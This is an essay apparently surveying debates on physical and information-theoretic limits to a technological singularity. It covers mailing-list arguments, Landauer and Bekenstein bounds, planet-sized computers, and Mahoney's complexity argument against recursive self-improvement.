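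The early replies were unsympathetic. Clemmensen expected exponential growth with occasional jumps in the rate, and saw no reason to predict a flattening just because the equations contained no singularity. He thought Planck's constant was many orders of magnitude away from affecting memory chips, and that obtaining enough mass would be a tighter limit than the speed of light. Lorrey expected new technologies to replace exhausted ones, "like a multistage rocket dropping off spent boosters".

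That evening Naam explained that he had used "level off" to mean only growth slower than hyperbolic, with no vertical asymptote. He then asked for numbers on how much computing a given volume can do before it collapses into a black hole, how much the whole universe can do, and how long a superintelligence from Earth would take to fill the galaxy.

In what he called a Continuing Challenge, Yudkowsky challenged anyone who proposed a physical limit on superintelligences to defend it against him first. He argued that a given volume could hold any amount of computing material, because negative matter could cancel its mass. He also claimed that the universe had infinite computing power, because physical processes use real numbers, which have infinitely many digits, and a clever being might exploit them. He said that filling the universe would take no time, because general relativity makes the speed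 of light "fundamentally arbitrary".

Sandberg answered the next day with three posts in seventeen minutes. He first complained that every argument against a flattening rested on the hope that a superintelligence would find a way around it. If technology developed at a constant pace, he expected a few centuries of fast progress, then millennia of slower progress, then millions of years at the ceiling. If progress kept accelerating as Vinge expected, the curve would rise faster than exponentially and then suddenly turn horizontal. The turn could be very sudden, because the hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity after four years passes a trillion times its starting level only about a ten-thousandth of a second before the four years are up.

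In the next post, Sandberg called it "fairly obvious" that the Bekenstein bound prevents technology from having a vertical asymptote. He then accepted Yudkowsky's challenge, on the condition that Yudkowsky use known physics or clearly marked extrapolations from it. Without that rule, Yudkowsky could always win by invoking angels or the "pink unicorn force".

Naam said he had never claimed that the constraints were unbreakable. He had noticed that technology often advances quickly until it reaches the limits of current theory, then slows until someone finds a better one. He wanted to know which bottlenecks were coming up, partly so that people could work on them.

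### Who has to prove what

Yudkowsky replied that a limit is real only if it is as unbreakable as the rule that two even numbers never add up to an odd one. If known physics allows a single exception, he argued, the limit is merely practical, and a superintelligence may be better at practical matters than people are. Because so many past predictions of limits had failed, he put the burden of proof on the "Constraintarian", the person claiming that a limit exists. Clemmensen made a milder version of the point, saying that the bounds came from human understanding of physics and could not be relied on if a superintelligence understood more.

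Naam called this a straw man because he had said from the start that a future being might see past the apparent limits. He wanted people to reason from what they knew and compared the alternative to sticking one's head in the sand.

Yudkowsky's standard is reasonable for anyone who claims that a singularity is impossible under any physics. Naam made no such claim, and Sandberg's argument doesn't need it. Both rely only on the weaker claim that known physics offers no route to infinity. Anyone who still predicts infinite progress then has to supply a route, and expecting somebody cleverer to find one is not evidence that it exists.

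Arguing for a singularity is also harder than arguing against one, because a single working limit stops the curve. Its defenders need an exception to every limit on memory, speed and energy. Yudkowsky offered exceptions one at a time, but they must all work together in the same machine.

His remark that the laws of physics "change all the time" is fair, but new physics can add limits as well as remove them. When Sandberg described the long-run limits in September 1997, he allowed for a universe that ends by collapsing in a Big Crunch. Within about a year, the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating made a Big Crunch unlikely, but it also implied that most of the universe is permanently out of reach.

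### Which of the escapes survive

Negative matter was the best of Yudkowsky's suggestions, because something like it exists. Sandberg argued that if matter could have negative energy, empty space would decay into it, and that the "energy conditions" of general relativity forbid negative energy except in the Casimir effect. Yudkowsky used that exception to propose computing between two charged plates. The energy conditions are weak support for Sandberg's argument, since physicists add them to general relativity as assumptions and quantum effects can violate them.

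Later that night, the programmer John Clark explained the effect in his own post, *Constraints on the Singularity* (Clark, 1997). Two mirrors placed very close together exclude some wavelengths of the fluctuations that fill empty space, so the gap contains less energy than the vacuum outside. If the outside vacuum counts as zero, the gap has negative mass. Physicists had recently measured the resulting force. For ideal plates a thousandth of a millimetre apart, the standard formula gives a negative mass of only about three hydrogen atoms per square metre. The plates weigh far more, so the whole device has positive mass.

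The Bekenstein bound was less secure in 1997 than Sandberg made it sound. Ten months earlier, Clark (1996) had told the list in *The Bekenstein Bound* that none of the proofs he knew held up well under scrutiny, although he thought the bound was probably true. Casini's exact version came only in 2008. It follows from quantum field theory, which also predicts the Casimir effect, so negative energy of that kind can't violate it.

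Computing with real numbers faces stronger objections. A machine that could store a real number exactly and read it back would have infinite memory, but Sandberg pointed out that quantum mechanics seems to rule out arbitrary precision. Reading a position on a one-metre ruler to the nearest Planck length would give only about 116 bits. Clark considered Yudkowsky's idea of using a chaotic system instead. Each run gives one more point, but infinitely many patterns fit any finite set of points, so finding the exact pattern would take infinitely many runs. When Sandberg asked for a physical process that no ordinary computer could simulate, Yudkowsky remembered that the physicist Roger Penrose had given an example, but he didn't remember the details.

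The remaining option is time travel, because a computer that could send its output into the past could run for any length of time and still deliver the answer immediately. Yudkowsky relied on physicist Frank Tipler's solution of general relativity, in which a massive spinning cylinder bends spacetime enough to create time loops. The list had discussed it the year before. Tipler's cylinder is infinitely long, and Clark (1996), in *Singularity Worship*, objected that nobody knew whether a finite one would work. Sandberg (1996) agreed, but pointed out that general relativity has many other solutions that allow time travel or faster-than-light travel, including wormholes and warp drives. In 1999, Sandberg raised another problem with the cylinder, which was how to keep it from collapsing into a ball.

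Yudkowsky was right that general relativity alone permits time loops, but Sandberg answered that a solution to the equations need not describe our universe. Our universe looks close to the standard expanding model, in which nothing travels faster than light. Building a time loop inside it looks very hard. A wormhole needs negative energy to stay open, and calculations suggest that vacuum energy would resist a loop's formation. Without a complete theory of quantum gravity, nobody can be certain that building one is impossible.

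A less exotic trick relies on time running slowly near a massive object. Someone could wait close to a black hole while a computer far away worked for centuries. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, conclude that such schemes cannot give an unlimited speed-up, although part of their argument relies on conjectures about quantum gravity. If the observer and the computer can withstand energies up to E, the speed-up can grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) at most roughly E/ħ times per second. At one electronvolt, a typical energy for chemistry, that is 1.5 × 10¹⁵ times per second, so the bound rules out practically nothing except an infinite speed-up.

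None of the three escapes gives a workable route to infinite computation, and only time loops remain an open question in physics.

The speed of light also constrains fast minds more than Clark thought. He called it "not very constraining", because signals in the brain travel at about 100 metres a second and light travels three million times faster. Lorrey had suggested expressing this difference as a size. A brain signal crosses 15 centimetres, the width of a brain, in 1.5 milliseconds, and light covers 450 kilometres in the same time. A machine 450 kilometres across could therefore coordinate its parts as well as a brain does, provided it thought at human speed. To do so at a million times human speed, it would have to fit into 45 centimetres, and at the billion times that Clark imagined, into less than half a millimetre. A larger machine could still think that fast, but signals between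 its parts would take longer, relative to its speed of thought, than they do in a brain.

### Mahoney's count of the universe's information

Matt Mahoney put a number on the finite universe a decade later. Mahoney (2008), in *Evidence that the universe is simulated*, told SL4 that about 10¹²² bits are enough to describe the universe's quantum state. He was arguing that a computer could be simulating the universe, and its finite information was one of his four pieces of evidence. With T for the age of the universe, his estimate was

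S ≈ c⁵T²/(ħG)

In March Mahoney explained where the formula came from. Photons in a box of length R can only have energies that are whole multiples of hc/R. If the box contains a total mass m, there are N = mcR/h of these units to share among the photons. Mahoney counted the ways of sharing them and got about N bits. He then set R to the distance light travels in the age of the universe, and m to the mass of a black hole of that size. This gives the formula, apart from small constants.

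Jeff Jones, another SL4 member, thought that if this was the right answer, Mahoney had reached it by coincidence. The number of standing waves in a box grows with its volume, but the most information it can hold grows with its surface area. Scientific American (2003) had presented this limit, known as the holographic principle, to general readers as a finding that defies common sense. Jones explained that gravity makes the possible wave patterns depend on one another, so there are fewer independent bits than a count by volume suggests.

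Mahoney had a partial answer, because his final formula does grow with area. A black hole's mass is proportional to its radius, so mR is proportional to R². But his count of photon states is wrong. Photons are identical, so all that matters is how many of them have each energy. There are 190,569,292 ways to split 100 units of energy among them, which is less than 28 bits, whereas Mahoney's rule gives about 100. For N units of energy, the number of bits grows only as √N in a one-dimensional box and as N^(3/4) in a three-dimensional box. For N = 10¹²², the three-dimensional rule gives between 10⁹¹ and 10⁹² bits, close to Lloyd's 10⁹⁰ for matter turned into radiation.

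So 10¹²² is a reasonable figure for the holographic maximum, and Jones was right that the photons don't explain it. Mahoney also found it striking that dividing the volume of the universe by 10¹²² gives roughly the volume of a proton. The match is temporary, because the volume per bit grows in proportion to the age of the universe while protons stay the same size.

### Mahoney's timetable

On 18 November 2019 Mahoney posted a fuller argument to the AGI list, which ended "we already know that physics doesn't allow a singularity." He gave three reasons and worked out only the third in numbers. First, producing AGI takes a whole civilisation, which is a much higher threshold than matching one human. Second, nobody can learn faster than experiments run, and experiments on human lifespan take decades. Third, intelligence depends on knowledge and computing power, and physics limits the growth of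 both in ways that people can calculate many generations ahead.

He estimated the world's computing power at 10²⁰ bit operations per second and assumed that it would keep growing tenfold every five years, as it had since 1950. Transistors would soon stop shrinking, so nanotechnology would have to take over. He then compared the energy that different systems use per operation.

He divided the brain's 20 watts among 6 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each handling ten bits a second, and got about 10⁻¹⁵ joules per bit. For copying a bit of DNA he got 10⁻¹⁷ joules. At that rate, all life on Earth, running on the 250 terawatts that plants capture from sunlight, performs about 10³¹ operations a second, most of them in making proteins. His figure of 10⁻⁹ joules for transistors is a slip, since his own inputs, 15 billion FLOP per joule and 32 bit operations per FLOP, give 2 × 10⁻¹² joules. This doesn't affect his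 dates, because he projected those from total capacity.

A more relevant error is that Mahoney put the Landauer limit at 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at room temperature, which is ten times too high. With the correct limit, the same power allows ten times as many operations. At Mahoney's growth rate, a tenfold increase takes five years, so every date after the one for the biosphere should be five years later.

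| Stage | Bit operations per second (Mahoney) | Mahoney's date | Date with the correct limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| World's computers | 10²⁰ | 2019 | 2019 |
| All life on Earth | 10³¹ | 2080s | 2080s |
| Landauer limit, using sunlight that reaches Earth | 10³⁶ | about 2110 | about 2115 |
| Whole output of the Sun, at room temperature | 2 × 10⁴⁵ | 2150s | about 2160 |
| Whole output of the Sun, at 3 kelvin | 10⁴⁷ | 2160s | about 2170 |

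Other errors matter just as little. Even a hundredfold error in Mahoney's starting figure changes the dates by only ten years. By his rule, all the world's computers together would perform about 2.5 × 10²¹ bit operations a second in late 2026. One 100-megawatt data centre full of Rubin chips would perform 7 × 10²¹, if each 8-bit FLOP counts as ten bit operations, so either his starting figure was too low or growth has been faster than he assumed.

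The growth rate matters far more. Going from 10²⁰ to 10³⁶ requires sixteen tenfold increases, which take 80 years at five years each, 32 at two, and 160 at ten. Physics doesn't determine this rate. Lloyd called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and people who expect a singularity expect the rate to rise. Mahoney's ceilings come from physics, but his dates assume a constant rate, which is the point in dispute.

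Mahoney's dates for the Sun also look early. Once computers reach the Landauer limit, conventional computing can grow only by using more power or lower temperatures. To keep his pace, power use would have to rise by 58% a year for 46 years, a two-billion-fold increase. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) calls it dramatic that AI might raise the growth of electricity use from 3% to 15% a year. At 15%, the two-billion-fold increase would take about 150 years.

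For the final stage, Mahoney imagined a sphere around the Sun with a radius 10,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Its outer surface would be so large that it would cool to about 3 kelvin, which lowers the Landauer limit on the energy needed for each operation a hundredfold. He calculated that the Sun's output could lift the mass of the Earth into space in about a week, and that of Jupiter in about a century. Spread over such a sphere, though, all of Jupiter would come to about 70 milligrams per square metre, roughly a thousandth of the weight of office paper. A signal would also take nearly four months to cross the sphere, so the machine would be very slow to coordinate.

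Mahoney's conclusion holds if a singularity means infinite progress, but not if it means an intelligence explosion, because on his own timetable computing power grows by a factor of 10²⁷ in about 150 years.

### Why growth must eventually slow to a cube

Mahoney also expected that speed-of-light delays would end exponential growth. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early work on digital currency, had explained why in a 2011 essay that called the singularity "basically a religious idea". Computing requires particles, and a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light fills a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time, so over the long run the number of particles within reach can grow no faster than that. Szabo thought actual growth would probably be much slower, because space is mostly empty. Sandberg had stated the same cubic limit on the Extropians list in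 September 1997.

This result is stronger than ruling out infinity, because it also rules out exponential growth that continues forever. Under a cubic law, the volume doubles each time t rises by 26%. A civilisation that has been expanding for 100 years needs another 26 years to double its volume, and after 10,000 years it needs another 2,600.

The slowdown would come soon after a civilisation was using all the power of its own star. Ord points out that the Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy. At Mahoney's rate, computing would need the power of all 200 billion within 57 years of needing all of the Sun's. Light takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, and even ships travelling at the speed of light could reach only a few thousand stars in 57 years.

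Even cubic growth would end once a civilisation had filled the finite volume that an accelerating universe leaves within its reach.

Szabo concluded that every curve that looks exponential will turn into something like an S-curve. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, a reply to Kurzweil, argues that once growth starts to fall below an exponential, only about a factor of ten of growth remains. This is correct for the logistic, the simplest S-curve, which has reached a tenth of its ceiling when it is 10% below the matching exponential. But the rule does not predict when growth will start to fall below the exponential. It also describes a single curve, and if Lorrey's rocket stages are a good analogy, a new technology can start another curve before the old one levels off.

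Some recent critics use physical limits differently. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that poorly supported assumptions about growth underlie the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. According to a *Summary* of the paper, one of his reasons is that heat and rising costs are already making chips harder to improve. This kind of argument needs limits that slow progress near today's level, and the Bekenstein bound is much too high to do that.

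## The case that finite limits still leave room for an intelligence explosion

Most defenders of an intelligence explosion accepted that the universe is finite. They replied that the argument from physics refutes only infinite progress, and that a limit far above the human level leaves room for everything they predicted. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a list of common objections with short answers, says the limits exist but "they easily allow the intelligence required to transform the solar system". Changing the claim this way is reasonable, since even a critic like Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as accelerating growth that leads to a discontinuity in human history, without requiring that growth to be infinite.

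Kurzweil (2005), in the *Epilogue* to *The Singularity Is Near*, wrote that his singularity would reach "vast levels", but not infinite levels, of anything measurable. He put the capacity of the whole universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations a second. If anything, that is too low, because Lloyd's limit on speed was about 10¹⁰² operations a second, and Lloyd's 10⁹⁰ was a number of bits. Kurzweil estimated that all human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations a second. One kilogram of matter, computing without becoming a fireball, could perform 10⁴², or ten thousand trillion times as many.

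Kurzweil's dates are much less secure than his ceiling. He expected civilisation to have 10⁶⁰ calculations a second in 2099. Even at 3 kelvin, the Sun's entire output could power only about 10⁴⁹ bit erasures a second, so his forecast requires either almost perfectly reversible computers or the power of a hundred billion more stars. In the *Epilogue*, he also qualifies his concession that intelligence has a finite limit, writing that a future civilisation could exceed any such limit if it could create and colonise other universes. He called this speculative, and nobody knows of a way to do it.

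### What a ceiling does to the arithmetic

Suppose that the first doubling of some capability takes 12 months, and that each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. After n doublings, the time in months is

t = 60(1 − 0.8ⁿ)

so the formula reaches infinity at 60 months. Now add a ceiling 13 orders of magnitude above the starting level. That is about 43 doublings, and 0.8⁴³ is roughly 0.00007. Growth therefore hits the ceiling 0.004 months, or about three hours, before the date on which the formula reaches infinity. Somebody who followed the curve month by month could not tell it from a true singularity until the last afternoon.

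If the ceiling is only 100 times the starting level, growth stops after about 46 months. That is still a great deal of progress in under four years, but the growth curve is far from vertical.

The ratio between one doubling and the next matters as much as the ceiling:

| Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to a hundredfold rise | Time to a rise of 10¹³ | Formula reaches infinity |
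|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 24 months | at 24 months |
| 0.8 | 46 months | 60 months | at 60 months |
| 1 | 80 months | 43 years | never |
| 1.1 | 106 months | about 600 years | never |

The rows are similar when the ceiling is low, with all of them reaching a hundredfold rise within nine years. They differ widely under a high ceiling, where a change from 0.8 to 1.1 lengthens five years to six centuries.

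Physical limits put a ceiling on intelligence, but we can infer little from them about how far that ceiling is above the human level. Loosemore and Goertzel's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* quotes Sandberg's impression of a workshop on the subject. He was struck by how confident people were about the speed of self-improvement, even though they disagreed about whether it would be fast or slow.

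An obvious weakness of the example is that the 43rd doubling takes only 45 minutes. A minimum doubling time would prevent capability from reaching infinity in a finite time, as Ord proved, but it would still allow a finite explosion. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first twelve take as long as before and the rest take a month each. Capability then reaches the 13-order ceiling after about 87 months instead of 60.

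The useful quantities are the height of the ceiling and the ratio between doublings. Davidson and colleagues also expect real progress to level off, and they estimate separate ceilings for software, chip technology and chip production.

### How many generations the argument needs

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) worked out which parts of Good's argument still hold in a finite universe. He agreed that the doubling series can't go on forever if relativity and quantum mechanics are right, or if energy is merely finite. But he thought the argument still gave some reason to expect machines to push speed and intelligence towards whatever the limits are. He argued that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach those limits.

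Chalmers's version has three steps. First, people build a machine as intelligent as an average human. That machine leads to one more intelligent than any human, which in turn leads to one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, which is cautious by the standards of the mailing lists.

The last step depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis doesn't have to hold indefinitely. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, it only has to hold for 49 generations for intelligence to increase a hundredfold.

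An intelligence explosion could fail long before it reaches these limits. Chalmers considered a case in which a 10% gain makes possible a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, these gains never total more than about 21%, however many generations there are. He thought diminishing returns might be the most serious obstacle of this kind, but answered that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in design, so returns could grow instead of shrinking. Alan Turing, for example, designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing comparable. The example is weaker than it looks because it compares two designers facing the same problem, which doesn't show whether the next problem is harder.

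Chalmers also showed that the argument works without assuming a single thing called intelligence, as long as some ability helps its owner build systems with more of that ability. Programming is a plausible candidate. Other abilities would then rise to the extent that they correlate with programming, and he expected scientific ability to rise with it more readily than, say, the capacity to be happy.

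He thought the most likely obstacle was motivation. People might decide not to build such machines, or the machines might decide not to build their successors.

### How far brains are from the limits

In 1997 Yudkowsky disputed every physical limit on superintelligence, but he later argued instead that the limits are far above human level. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions or billions of times faster.

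The lower figure comes from comparing the speeds of transistors and neurons. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, a ratio of at least ten million. If reproducing the effect of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence, dividing by a thousand leaves a factor of 10,000.

Only operations that must happen one after another count here, because operations that can run in parallel need more transistors but no more time. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they left out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, and that scientists don't agree on how much computation this takes. They would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in series. The calculation also ignores the time a chip spends fetching data, so it is better evidence that much faster thought is possible than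 that 10,000 is the right number.

Some people doubt that brains are so far from the limits. The essay *Brain Efficiency* treats that distance as central to how fast AI can take off. If brains use a million times more energy per operation than the practical minimum, hardware could improve on them roughly a million-fold, but if they are already close to the minimum, there is very little room for improvement.

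Even if the brain is energy-efficient, a machine could think much faster by using more power. If it used as much energy per thought as a brain, it could think 10,000 times as fast with 200 kilowatts instead of 20 watts, provided it could get rid of the heat. A car engine can deliver that much power.

### Faster thinking and greater intelligence

These arguments concern speed, and Hutter doubted that an explosion of speed would be an explosion of intelligence from anyone's perspective. He imagined a society of software minds in a virtual world and asked what the minds inside and the people outside would notice as the computers running it improved.

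If computers speed up simulated minds and their world together, the inhabitants notice no change within that world, because their clocks, conversations and careers all speed up by the same factor. If they can look out, they see the outside world slowing down. If the speed grew hyperbolically, an endless future for them would fit into a finite time for everyone else.

The people outside see the society become too fast to follow. For a while they can record it and play it back slowly, with a growing delay. Eventually they can't record it either, and Hutter thought the activity might look like noise, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data. So perhaps neither the people outside nor those inside would ever observe an intelligence explosion.

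The extra computing power could instead be used to add minds or speed them up. If it adds more minds of the same kind, each one stays as intelligent as before, and the society as a whole may or may not become more intelligent. If it speeds up the minds but not their surroundings, they have longer to think about each observation. Their decisions should improve, but only up to a point, because anyone can work out only so much from a fixed amount of evidence.

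Hutter's puzzle is a problem for anyone who hopes to watch an intelligence explosion happen, but it matters less for observing the effects. People outside could still count the diseases cured or check a proof they could not have found themselves.

He also distinguished inward growth, which turns a fixed amount of matter into better computers, from outward growth, which turns more matter into computers. Outsiders could survive inward growth, but outward growth would make them compete for resources with something cleverer. Kurzweil (2002), in *The Intelligent Universe*, had used the same distinction to forecast that growth would go both ways until the finest structures of matter became a barrier, and then mostly outwards, filling the solar system in the twenty-second century. The difference matters for the explosion because the speed of light eventually limits outward growth to the cube of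 time. Any exponential growth after that has to be inward, where the limits per kilogram apply.

### Whether intelligence has a low ceiling

A high limit on computing power need not mean a high limit on intelligence. Tic-tac-toe has a perfect strategy, which children learn, and more computing cannot improve on it. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it by searching every line of play is far beyond any present computer, so there is still room to play better.

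Hutter thought the wider world might resemble chess. He and his colleague Shane Legg had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure averages an agent's performance over all environments, weighting simple ones more heavily, and gives a number between 0 and 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, has the highest possible score, so intelligence on this definition has an upper bound.

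Whether a finite limit on intelligence rules out an explosion depends partly on the scale. If a chess program's score I, where 1 is perfect play, equals t at time t, it rises steadily to 1 at t = 1. If the same program's intelligence is measured as 1/(1 − I), it goes to infinity at the same moment. Hutter found the original scale more natural, but allowed that a tiny advantage might be decisive among nearly perfect competitors. He doubted that people were near the top of the scale but couldn't rule it out.

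Another possibility is that intelligence keeps rising with computing power, but only logarithmically, so that an enormous increase in computing power produces a much smaller increase in ability. *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, estimates that nearly the whole human range, some 90 IQ points, corresponds to about two orders of magnitude of effective training compute (computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms). At that rate, 13 more orders of magnitude would add about 600 points, though nobody knows what those points would mean, because IQ is a way of ranking people. An IQ of 3000, a figure that people on the site had mentioned, would take more than 60 orders of magnitude, and the post suggests that it may be out of reach even for a civilisation with all the power of its star.

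*Limits of the Technological Singularity* makes the related argument that exponential growth in cognitive power need not bring matching gains in the ability to predict, which the paper treats as the main function of thinking.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, argued from limits of this nearer kind in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. Some of the limits he cited were physical, such as the speed of light, and others were regularities found in complex systems. For example, primates' brain size correlates with the size of their social groups, and seems to limit people to between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Walsh suggested that intelligence, which is also complex, might have a similar limit. He saw no reason to think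 that humans had reached it or that it was far above them.

A limit at ten times the human level would prevent most of what people mean by an intelligence explosion, but Walsh did not identify one. The limit on how many friends a primate can keep track of might not apply to a machine with more memory.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had earlier listed much the same objections. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replied that limits do exist but may be so far away that growth would still look like an explosion. That is correct, but it leaves the two of them disagreeing about how far away the limits are, which neither had measured. He also suggested that the constants of physics might be changing faster than intelligence improves, so that machines would never catch up with the limits, though growth that slow would hardly be an explosion.

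They disagreed about diminishing returns as well. Walsh pointed out that if each generation improves by half as much as the last, a system could improve itself forever without getting beyond double its original intelligence. Yampolskiy answered that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity, as they do in the harmonic series:

1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …

The mathematics is correct, but this series grows very slowly. It needs 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 10⁴³ to pass 100. If each term is one generation of machines, Yampolskiy's example grows without limit but doesn't explode unless the generations also get shorter extremely quickly.

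### Large minds and slow signals

If the ceiling is high and machines begin to approach it, they can't simply keep getting bigger. Sandberg's 1999 study of planet-sized computers, which list members called Jupiter brains, explains why.

Weight is one limit on size, since a solid ball of diamond with a radius of more than about 9,800 kilometres would crush itself at the centre. Halving the density doubles the possible radius and allows four times the mass, but signals then have twice as far to travel.

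Heat is worse. A sphere's volume grows with the cube of its radius and its surface only with the square, so a larger machine has less surface through which to cool each cubic metre. If it produces P watts per cubic metre and its surface can't get hotter than T, the largest radius is

r = 3σT⁴/P

where σ is the constant in the law of thermal radiation, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. At 1,000 kelvin and one watt per cubic metre, this gives 170 kilometres. A brain produces something like 15,000 watts per cubic metre, and at that density the limit is about 11 metres. Pipes and radiators help, but they take up room and lengthen the connections.

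Another limit is signal delay, which grows with size. Sandberg compared the time a signal takes to cross a machine with the time the machine takes for one processing step. For a human brain, both are roughly a millisecond. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's.

Jupiter is about 140,000 kilometres across, so light takes nearly half a second to cross it. A 3-gigahertz processor goes through 1.4 billion cycles in that time. Sandberg's designs assume switches that take a trillionth of a second, which makes the mismatch larger still:

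| Machine | Typical signal delay | One step | Steps per delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 0.001 seconds | 0.001 seconds | 1 |
| Sandberg's "Zeus", 18,000 km across | 0.04 seconds | 10⁻¹² seconds | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| A machine the size of Jupiter | 0.5 seconds | 10⁻¹² seconds | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Sandberg's "Uranos", a swarm around the Sun | 660 seconds | 10⁻¹² seconds | 7 × 10¹⁴ |

The human mind acts as a whole over a few tenths of a second. Sandberg concluded that a human-like mind running at normal speed could span at most 30,000 kilometres before delays slowed it down. A human-like mind spread across Jupiter would run about five times more slowly than a person's.

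Zeus, a ball of diamond-like material with nearly twice the mass of the Earth, shows how the limits interact. Its processors are about a third of a millimetre wide, so light can cross one in a single step. Sandberg arranged them like the cortex of a brain, in a layer 1,350 metres thick on the surface, because the wiring fills almost the entire interior. That layer has room for about 5 × 10²⁸ processors. Sandberg gives 5 × 10³⁷, which doesn't fit his own volumes. If each processor performs one operation per step, Zeus performs about 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

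Zeus runs at 4 kelvin to keep errors low. Although it is larger than the Earth, at that temperature it can radiate only ten billion watts, which limits it to erasing 2.6 × 10³² bits a second. At most about one in 200 million of its operations can therefore erase information, and the rest must be reversible. Uranos, the swarm of separate machines around the Sun, is much hotter and can erase some 30 trillion times as many bits a second as Zeus, but messages between its parts take eleven minutes.

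Sandberg did not think delay ruled out large minds. In people, fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower ones act only when needed. A larger mind could have more levels, with the highest ones very slow and unaware of their slowness. Resch (2023) described the same trade-off in *Limiting factor to the Intelligence Singularity?* on the Extropians' present-day list. More volume gives more memory but slows any work that can't be split into parallel parts.

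### Henson's case for small minds

Keith Henson, a space activist who took part in the early Extropians discussions of Jupiter brains, came to believe that nobody would want to be one. His *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* starts with people who have copied their minds into computers. Thinking faster than one's rivals is an advantage, so everybody speeds up as far as the hardware allows, which he supposes is a million times.

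Communication delays then become very long. A message to the far side of the Earth and back takes about an eighth of a second, which would feel like a day and a half. A round trip to the Moon would feel like a month, and one to the opposite side of the Earth's orbit like more than 60 years. Henson doubted that a society could hold together across such delays. His own figures for them are higher, but his argument doesn't depend on them.

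If people running at a million times human speed will tolerate conversational pauses of up to two subjective seconds, they must all live within 300 metres of each other. Henson pictured a hollow sphere of that width, sunk in the deep ocean for cooling, with each mind in a box about the size of a coffee cup. One layer of boxes would hold 28 million people. Each further tenfold increase in speed shrinks the sphere's width tenfold and its population a hundredfold, so only 2,800 people could live together at a hundred million times human speed. He saw an early sign of the same pressure in trading firms that pay to put their computers a few microseconds closer to the exchange.

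Henson's plan relies on hardware much more energy-efficient than brains. He gives each mind 20 kilowatts, a thousand times what a brain uses, to run a million times as fast. If brains are close to the practical minimum of energy for the computation they do, each mind would need 20 megawatts. The litre of seawater per second that he allots to each mind could not carry away that much heat, so the communities would have to be slower or more spread out.

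His two-second rule is also a choice. It describes conversation, but people ran empires and sciences by letter for centuries. One commenter pointed out that a fast mind could work on a thousand other projects while waiting for an answer. Another, Tim Freeman, objected that small communities can still found new ones, and that the universe might fill up with computers anyway, under the control of "a bunch of squabbling fiefdoms".

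## Whether a program can improve itself without new information

The limits discussed so far apply to hardware. In 2008 Matt Mahoney argued on SL4 that software is also limited, even on a computer with unlimited speed and memory. In his view, a program that receives no outside information will contain hardly more information than it started with, no matter how many times it rewrites itself.

### Mahoney's case on SL4

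The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. A string of a million digits in which 0 and 1 alternate has a complexity of only about 200 bits, because the instruction "print 01 500,000 times" produces it. A million coin flips, written as 0s and 1s, almost certainly have no such shortcut, so the shortest program has to contain the whole string and the complexity is about a million bits. The first million digits of π look just as random, but a short program can calculate them, so their complexity is low. Running time doesn't count, so the output of a 200-bit program has a complexity of at most 200 bits even if the program takes a trillion years to finish.

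Suppose a program P outputs another program, Q. Then P is a description of Q, because anyone who has P can run it and get Q. The complexity of Q therefore can't exceed that of P by more than a small constant, which covers the instruction to run P.

Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, asked the list whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement. He wanted a simulated world in which agents make themselves more intelligent using methods they work out themselves. Evolution did not count if something outside the agents decided which changes to keep. He argued against the idea partly on the grounds that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, "cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity" (also called Kolmogorov complexity). He also argued that no agent can reliably build or recognise a smarter one, because an agent with that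 ability "would already be that smart".

Taken literally, the first claim is false. Peter de Blanc, another SL4 member, imagined a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number in the copy's memory. It has infinitely many different descendants, but only finitely many machines are as simple as the first one or simpler, so at some point one of those machines must produce a more complex one. Thomas McCabe replied that this was correct but beside the point, because a theorem close to Mahoney's claim is true. Under that theorem, the complexity of a program's output is at most the sum of the program's complexity, its input's complexity and a small constant.

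### Thirty bits after a billion generations

In September 2008 Mahoney posted a draft paper with a formal definition of a self-improving program. As Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, summarises it, the definition has five parts:

1. A goal is a function G that gives every possible output a score.
2. P(t) is the output of program P when it receives the number t as input and has t steps to run, or 0 if it hasn't finished by then. P has the goal G if, from some point on, its score never falls as t grows and always rises again eventually.
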